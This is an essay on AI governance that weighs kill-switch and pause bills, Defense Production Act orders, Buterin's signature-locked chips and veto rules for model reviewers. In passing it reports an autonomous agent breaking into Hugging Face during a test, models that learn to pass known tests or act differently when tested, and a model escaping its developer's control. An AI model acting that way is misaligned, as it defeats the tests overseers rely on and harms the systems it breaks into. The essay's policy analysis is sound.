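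The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after a covered incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill would also order operators to take a precaution by requiring them to keep a working way to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million the year before.

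Shutting down a widely used system can itself cause harm, so the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mentions moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, as well as the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties.

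The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the strictest default. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would halt the training, modification and fine-tuning of models above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Unreleased models would stay unreleased. Some people who recklessly broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

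Tying the end of the pause to staffing would let people outside the department prolong it. A president could leave posts vacant, or Congress could refuse to fund them, without having to show that any model was dangerous. A ban on modification could also hinder safety, since developers often repair a flaw by training the model further. The law would need a clear exception for such repairs.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators had a separate draft that would allow the government to block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

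The November elections changed the first of these obstacles more than the second. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects openings for legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and all Democrats agreed, they would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

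### Orders to supply the government

Congress is debating a veto power, but the president has had a directive power since the Korean War. Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can require a company to accept an order and fill it before its other work, if the president considers this necessary for national defence. It can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include chips or space in data centres. The act's definition of "national defence" extends beyond the armed forces to areas such as critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness.

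The same act can support mild measures, such as President Biden's 2023 requirement that companies report test results. The power to place orders is different because the company can't comply by doing nothing, and the government gets to use what it orders.

It is less clear whether the government could have used the act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's two limits. The Commerce Department's rules normally allow a company to reject an order for a product it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a new product, or that the limits were part of its terms. But the department can direct a company to accept such an order, and a court might defer to the department in a military emergency. Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no judge had to decide. The act's main powers lapse unless Congress renews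 them, so legislators have a regular opportunity to state whether those powers cover custom-built AI.

### More power to command than to refuse

Of these authorities, only the EU already has a general power to take a model off the market for safety reasons, which it can use only after release. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would give American officials emergency vetoes. Anthropic's framework could produce a slower veto through the courts. Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would block training by default, much as China's registration rules can hold back a public service until its provider has filed.

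The state laws, OpenAI's blueprint and the audits in the Great American AI Act draft would mostly give officials and the public information. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill adds a sales ban, but for the same purpose. Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord cannot even compel disclosure, although a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may treat them as binding.

The government's authority to direct what AI is used for comes mainly from the Defense Production Act, and the June order adds a little influence over who receives a model early. American law therefore grants less veto power than directive power, which is the easier of the two to abuse. An official who wants a model for the army can start from the Defense Production Act, which was written for orders of that type, but one who is worried about a model has to persuade its developer or use a law written for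 another purpose.

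## Rules that keep a veto from becoming command

A legislature that gave a regulator a real veto over AI models would also have to stop officials from trading approval for concessions, as some have done with mergers and chip exports. It could write several limits into the statute, but most would also make the regulator worse at stopping dangerous models or slower to approve safe ones.

### Limits on the regulator

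Narrow grounds for refusal stop an official from blocking a model because of its output about the government or because of who built it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act draft covers foreseeable catastrophic risks, using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. These thresholds don't set a minimum probability, so an official could call a one-in-a-million chance of such harm foreseeable. A veto on these grounds would also need a minimum probability or a specific test result. Narrow grounds also leave out hazards that nobody foresaw. The regulator would have to wait for the legislature to add them, which could take years if its members disagreed.

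Published criteria let a developer check that the regulator has applied the same standard to its rivals, as Anthropic's framework would require for equally capable models. But they also tell developers what to train for, and a model can learn to pass a known set of questions while keeping the dangerous ability. The regulator could publish the pass mark and the abilities it tests but keep the questions secret. To prove that it had not rewritten them for one applicant, it could publish in advance a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the questions. A judge could later recompute the code, which would be different if the questions had changed.

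A duty to approve every model that meets the criteria removes the official's bargaining power, because it closes the gap between *V* and *W*. This is probably the most valuable of the limits, but it is also the riskiest. If a model passed every test and a reviewer then noticed that it behaves differently when it detects a test, the regulator would still have to approve it. Rewriting the tests for pending applications would restore the discretion that the duty removed, so new tests should apply only to later applications. The regulator would also need a temporary emergency power for sudden discoveries.

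Written reasons make it harder to hide a political motive. An official can still invent a respectable reason, but it would have to be consistent with the reasons given in earlier cases. Officials should have to give reasons for approvals as well as refusals, because a minister may help a friend by approving a model that should have failed, and the friend will not complain. A full explanation of how a model could help make a pathogen might itself help someone make one, so the regulator would have to show that part of its reasons only to a court.

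A deadline can prevent an official from blocking a model by never ruling on the application, but what happens when the deadline passes matters more than its length. If the model may then go on sale, as new drugs could before 1962, an overloaded regulator will allow dangerous models onto the market. If the application is automatically rejected, the official can still block the model by doing nothing. A statute could avoid both problems by sending overdue applications to a separate panel with its own staff and thirty days to decide. The model would stay off the market a little longer, but the official who caused the delay would lose control of the decision.

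Quick access to a court protects a developer that refuses an improper deal. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would let companies challenge a block in federal court, though the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. A right to sue offers little protection if the case takes a year, so the statute could require a ruling within fourteen days and keep the model off the market until then. Judges working that fast will rarely master the technical evidence, so they may defer to the regulator or release a model that should have stayed blocked. They can more easily judge whether the regulator followed its own criteria, which is another reason to publish those criteria.

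The overseer should also not buy, own or use the systems it reviews. An agency that wants a model for its own work has a reason to hold up approval until it gets good terms, and one that owns shares in a developer gains by refusing the developer's rivals. In May 2026 the US administration was considering mandatory clearance for some frontier models, in an order that might also have limited companies' efforts to block government use of their models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. With both measures in force, a company waiting for clearance would have found it hard to refuse the army anything. The order Trump signed in June ruled out mandatory clearance.

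Reviewers still have to run a model to test it, and governments have good uses for AI. The bar should therefore cover the reviewing agency and its staff. Other departments should buy models through ordinary contracts, no earlier than other customers. The government would then give up any head start in using a new model for defence. The bar would also achieve little if a minister who wanted a model could dismiss the head of the agency reviewing it.

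### Buterin's all-or-nothing veto

These limits make it harder for officials to choose between developers, but a technical design could make that choice impossible. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, outlined such a design in *d/acc* (2025). He would use it only if legal liability for AI companies and users proved too weak.

Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Under his proposal, industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three digital signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a code that only its owner can produce but anyone can verify. Any one body could stop the hardware by withholding its signature.

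The signatures would not name any device, so the same three would unlock every machine. The signing bodies could not keep one company's data centre running without also giving its rivals the signatures to run theirs. Buterin adds that the chip could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. That would stop the bodies from passing them privately to a friend. The bodies could therefore only let all the machines run or make them all stop.

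The design would also cover militaries. Buterin thinks they are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt them from any ordinary safety law. Officials can write exceptions into a legal order to shut down, but not into a code that works on every machine.

The lack of exceptions is also the design's main weakness. If one company's model escaped its control, the signatories could respond only by stopping everyone's industrial AI hardware, including machines that hospitals relied on and that defenders were using against the escaped model. They would probably hesitate until the danger was extreme. For lesser dangers, governments would still need a power to act against one developer, which would bring back the problem of selectivity.

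Accidental stops would also be expensive. If a technical fault or a quarrel kept each body from signing in one week out of a thousand, the chance of at least one worldwide stop in a year would be about 14 per cent. Although the design prevents favouritism between developers, a government that controlled one signatory could threaten a stop to win concessions from every country at once.

Enforcement would be difficult because chips already in use lack the lock, and every major manufacturer would have to install it in new ones. Owners might also tamper with it. Buterin suggests random inspections, and he excludes consumer devices to avoid requiring kill switches in laptops. He admits that the plan has gaps and is only a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. He expects the system to place little burden on developers until someone uses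 it.

### How many reviewers should be able to block

Buterin's hardware needs all three bodies to approve, so any one of them can stop it. A regulator that asks several reviewers whether a model meets its criteria has to decide how many objections will block the model. Sah and Stiglitz studied this problem in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) for organisations that choose between good and bad projects.

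In their model, a committee of *n* members accepts a project if at least *k* of them approve. If each member approves independently with probability *p*, the chance of acceptance is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*. Requiring more approvals keeps out more bad projects, but also more good ones.

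Suppose three independent reviewers each object to a dangerous model with probability 0.8 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. If any one of them can block a model, a dangerous one gets through only when all three miss it, with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of dangerous models that the reviewers stop, followed by the percentage of safe models they stop.

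| Objections needed to block | Independent reviewers | Reviewers who always agree | One always approves | One always objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.2 / 27.1 | 80 / 10 | 96 / 19 | 100 / 100 |
| Two | 89.6 / 2.8 | 80 / 10 | 64 / 1 | 96 / 19 |
| Three | 51.2 / 0.1 | 80 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 64 / 1 |

If independent reviewers each stop 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, requiring two objections to block a model is better than relying on a single reviewer. Letting any one reviewer block a model catches most of the dangerous models this rule misses, but it also stops more than a quarter of the safe ones.

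The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Sah and Stiglitz use a ratio, β, which here is the expected loss from releasing every dangerous model divided by the expected gain from releasing every safe one. Under their conditions, any one of these reviewers should be able to block a release if β is above about 2.5, and all three should have to object if β is below about 0.07. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous and each safe model is worth $10 billion to society. Two objections should then be required if a dangerous release would cost between about $70 billion and $2.5 trillion, and one should be enough if it would cost more. A regulator might therefore let any reviewer block a model that could help start a pandemic, but require two objections for a smaller hazard.

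These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently, but real reviewers may not. They may use the same tests, come from the same few companies, or rely on the same misleading information from the developer. If they always reach the same verdict, three reviewers are no better than one under any rule. If they reach a shared verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, requiring two objections stops 84.8 per cent of dangerous models and 6.4 per cent of safe ones. Reviewers who use different methods may therefore help more than additional reviewers who use the same ones.

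Sah and Stiglitz also assume all members want the same thing, so their analysis does not cover a captured reviewer. Suppose one reviewer objects to every rival's model and approves everything from a friend. If one objection is enough to block a model, no rival ever gets one approved, while the friend's safe models fail 19 per cent of the time. If two objections are needed, safe models from rivals fail 19 per cent of the time and the friend's 1 per cent. Requiring three nearly removes the friend's advantage but lets through every dangerous model the friend submits. Requiring two therefore seems best when capture is a serious worry, although a captured reviewer can still do considerable harm.

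Adding reviewers also takes more money or time. If one objection is enough, the regulator could ask the reviewers in turn and stop at the first objection, an arrangement that Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy. A dangerous model would then need only 1.24 reviews on average. But a safe model that passed would wait for all three reviews, which would take six months if each took two.

### The cost of many vetoes

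Giving a separate agency a veto for each hazard can stop nearly everything. If every agency wrongly refused one safe model in ten, and their mistakes were independent, seven agencies would together block 52 per cent of safe models. The agencies could also demand too much money for their approval. A developer with $4 billion to lose from a refusal could pay $1 billion to each of four agencies, but it would abandon the release if a fifth demanded the same, even though each agency would have preferred a smaller payment to none.

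Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, describes the same problem with property. People tend to overuse a commons, such as a shared pasture, because everyone may use it and nobody can exclude anyone else. In an anticommons, several owners can each exclude the others, so the resource tends to go unused. The working-paper version begins with Moscow after communism, where many shops stood empty while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods. Heller warns that once too many people hold rights to exclude, reuniting those rights can be "brutal and slow". A government that creates a veto for each agency may find it just as hard to take away any of those vetoes.

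The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth gave a veto to every member of its parliament, the Sejm. By the later seventeenth century, a single deputy could use the *liberum veto*, or free veto, to end a session. This also cancelled all the laws the session had already passed, because they counted as one whole. Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, 32 of them because of the veto. A foreign power needed to bribe only one deputy to paralyse the parliament. By one count, Russia sponsored 11 vetoes between 1697 and 1763, and Prussia and France sponsored seven each.

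The veto also had benefits. *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* argues that it protected religious freedom and kept the peace in a deeply divided country while Europe saw violent religious conflict. *Liberum veto* reports that local assemblies made the most urgent decisions when a Sejm collapsed, and doubts that abolishing the veto earlier would have saved the state. *Incredible commitment* (2025) attributes the paralysis partly to individuals who had gained so much influence that they had less interest in the state's survival, and to a king too weak to settle their disputes. The Commonwealth abolished the veto in 1791, four years before its neighbours divided up the last of its territory.

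This history suggests two rules, though it does not prove that a few vetoes over AI would ruin a country. An objection should stop only the model it concerns, as early objections in the Sejm struck down only individual laws. Buterin's design deliberately breaks this rule, so bribing one of its signatories would be very valuable. Each agency's veto should also lapse unless the legislature renews it, because repealing it would require everyone who benefits from it to agree. Broadband Breakfast reports that the auditing rules in the draft Great American AI Act would expire this way after three years. The drawback is that developers could lobby against each renewal.

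### Emergency orders that expire

A veto over releases cannot address a danger that appears after a model is in use, or a recent theft of its weights. In these cases a regulator needs some power to order precautions. The statute could list the permitted orders, such as adding a safeguard, switching off a function, running a test or warning users. The regulator would have to name the hazard each order addressed, and could not use an order to decide what a system was for or who its customers would be.

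Where possible, the developer should be free to shut the system down instead of carrying out the order. Inaction would then satisfy the order, as it satisfies a veto. An order to respond to the theft of a model has to be an exception, because shutting down the original does nothing about the stolen copies.

An emergency order could lapse after fourteen days unless a separate body confirmed it, and each confirmation could last at most ninety days. The order's supporters would then have to persuade others to keep it, whereas if it lasted until repealed, they would only have to block the repeal, which veto-player theory suggests is often easy. The regulator might try to avoid the confirming body by reissuing the same order every two weeks, so a repeated order should require new evidence. Expiry works poorly for lasting dangers, because the confirming body would have to keep reviewing the same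 case, and a developer might delay repairs in the hope that the order would lapse.

Judges and engineers whom the regulator did not appoint could serve on the confirming body. They should be able to strike out parts of an order, so that they don't have to accept a pointless demand to keep a vital repair in the same order. They should not be able to add to it, because that would make them a second authority able to give developers instructions. They might still confirm nearly everything for fear of blame, and then their review would achieve little.

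A ban on exclusive government use would stop the regulator from ordering a company to remove a function for the public but keep it for the interior ministry. If a hacking ability were too dangerous for general release, the developer could offer it to anyone who met published security conditions, inside or outside the government. When an army wants a system that nobody else has, it should have to ask the legislature openly, under a law on military purchases, so that legislators can debate the purpose.

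### A minister with a favourite

Suppose the country where Alder, Birch and Cedar are based adopts all these rules and requires two of three reviewers to object before it blocks a model. Its technology minister wants Birch to beat Alder, because Birch has promised to build a data centre in her constituency. Alder has applied to release a safe model, and Birch has applied to release a dangerous one.

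The minister first asks the regulator to refuse Alder's model. If the model meets the published criteria, the regulator must approve it. She then asks for a delay, but after the deadline the application would go to a panel she does not control.

Her next idea is to find a reviewer who will object to Alder's model and approve Birch's. This raises the chance that the reviewers block Alder's safe model from 2.8 to 19 per cent, and the chance that Birch's dangerous one gets through from 10.4 to 36 per cent. Alder could appeal against a refusal and get a ruling within fourteen days. Birch would not appeal against its own approval, so the statute should let rivals and independent experts challenge it, even though some rivals would do so just to cause trouble.

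Choosing the reviewers at random would also help. If the regulator draws three from a pool of twelve, the minister's reviewer has a one-in-four chance of taking part. The chance that Birch's model gets through then falls to about 17 per cent, which is still too high for a model that could kill thousands of people. The limits on refusal protect Alder better than any of the rules protect the public from a corrupt approval.

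The minister could also press the regulator for an emergency order in the week of Alder's launch. If each lost day cost Alder $50 million, fourteen days would cost it $700 million, and Alder might offer her something to avoid that. If the confirming body had to rule within three days, the loss would fall to $150 million.

The regulator might do better by changing the criteria. She could announce that future models must pass a new security test, one that Birch already passes and that would take Alder a year to prepare for. The test would apply to everyone and address a real hazard, so a court might well uphold it. An outside expert body could review new criteria before they took effect, but established companies would probably supply many of its experts.

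These rules bind only the AI regulator. The minister's colleagues could still give Birch a defence contract or send Alder an export letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic. To prevent that, the legislature would have to add similar limits to its export and supply-chain laws.
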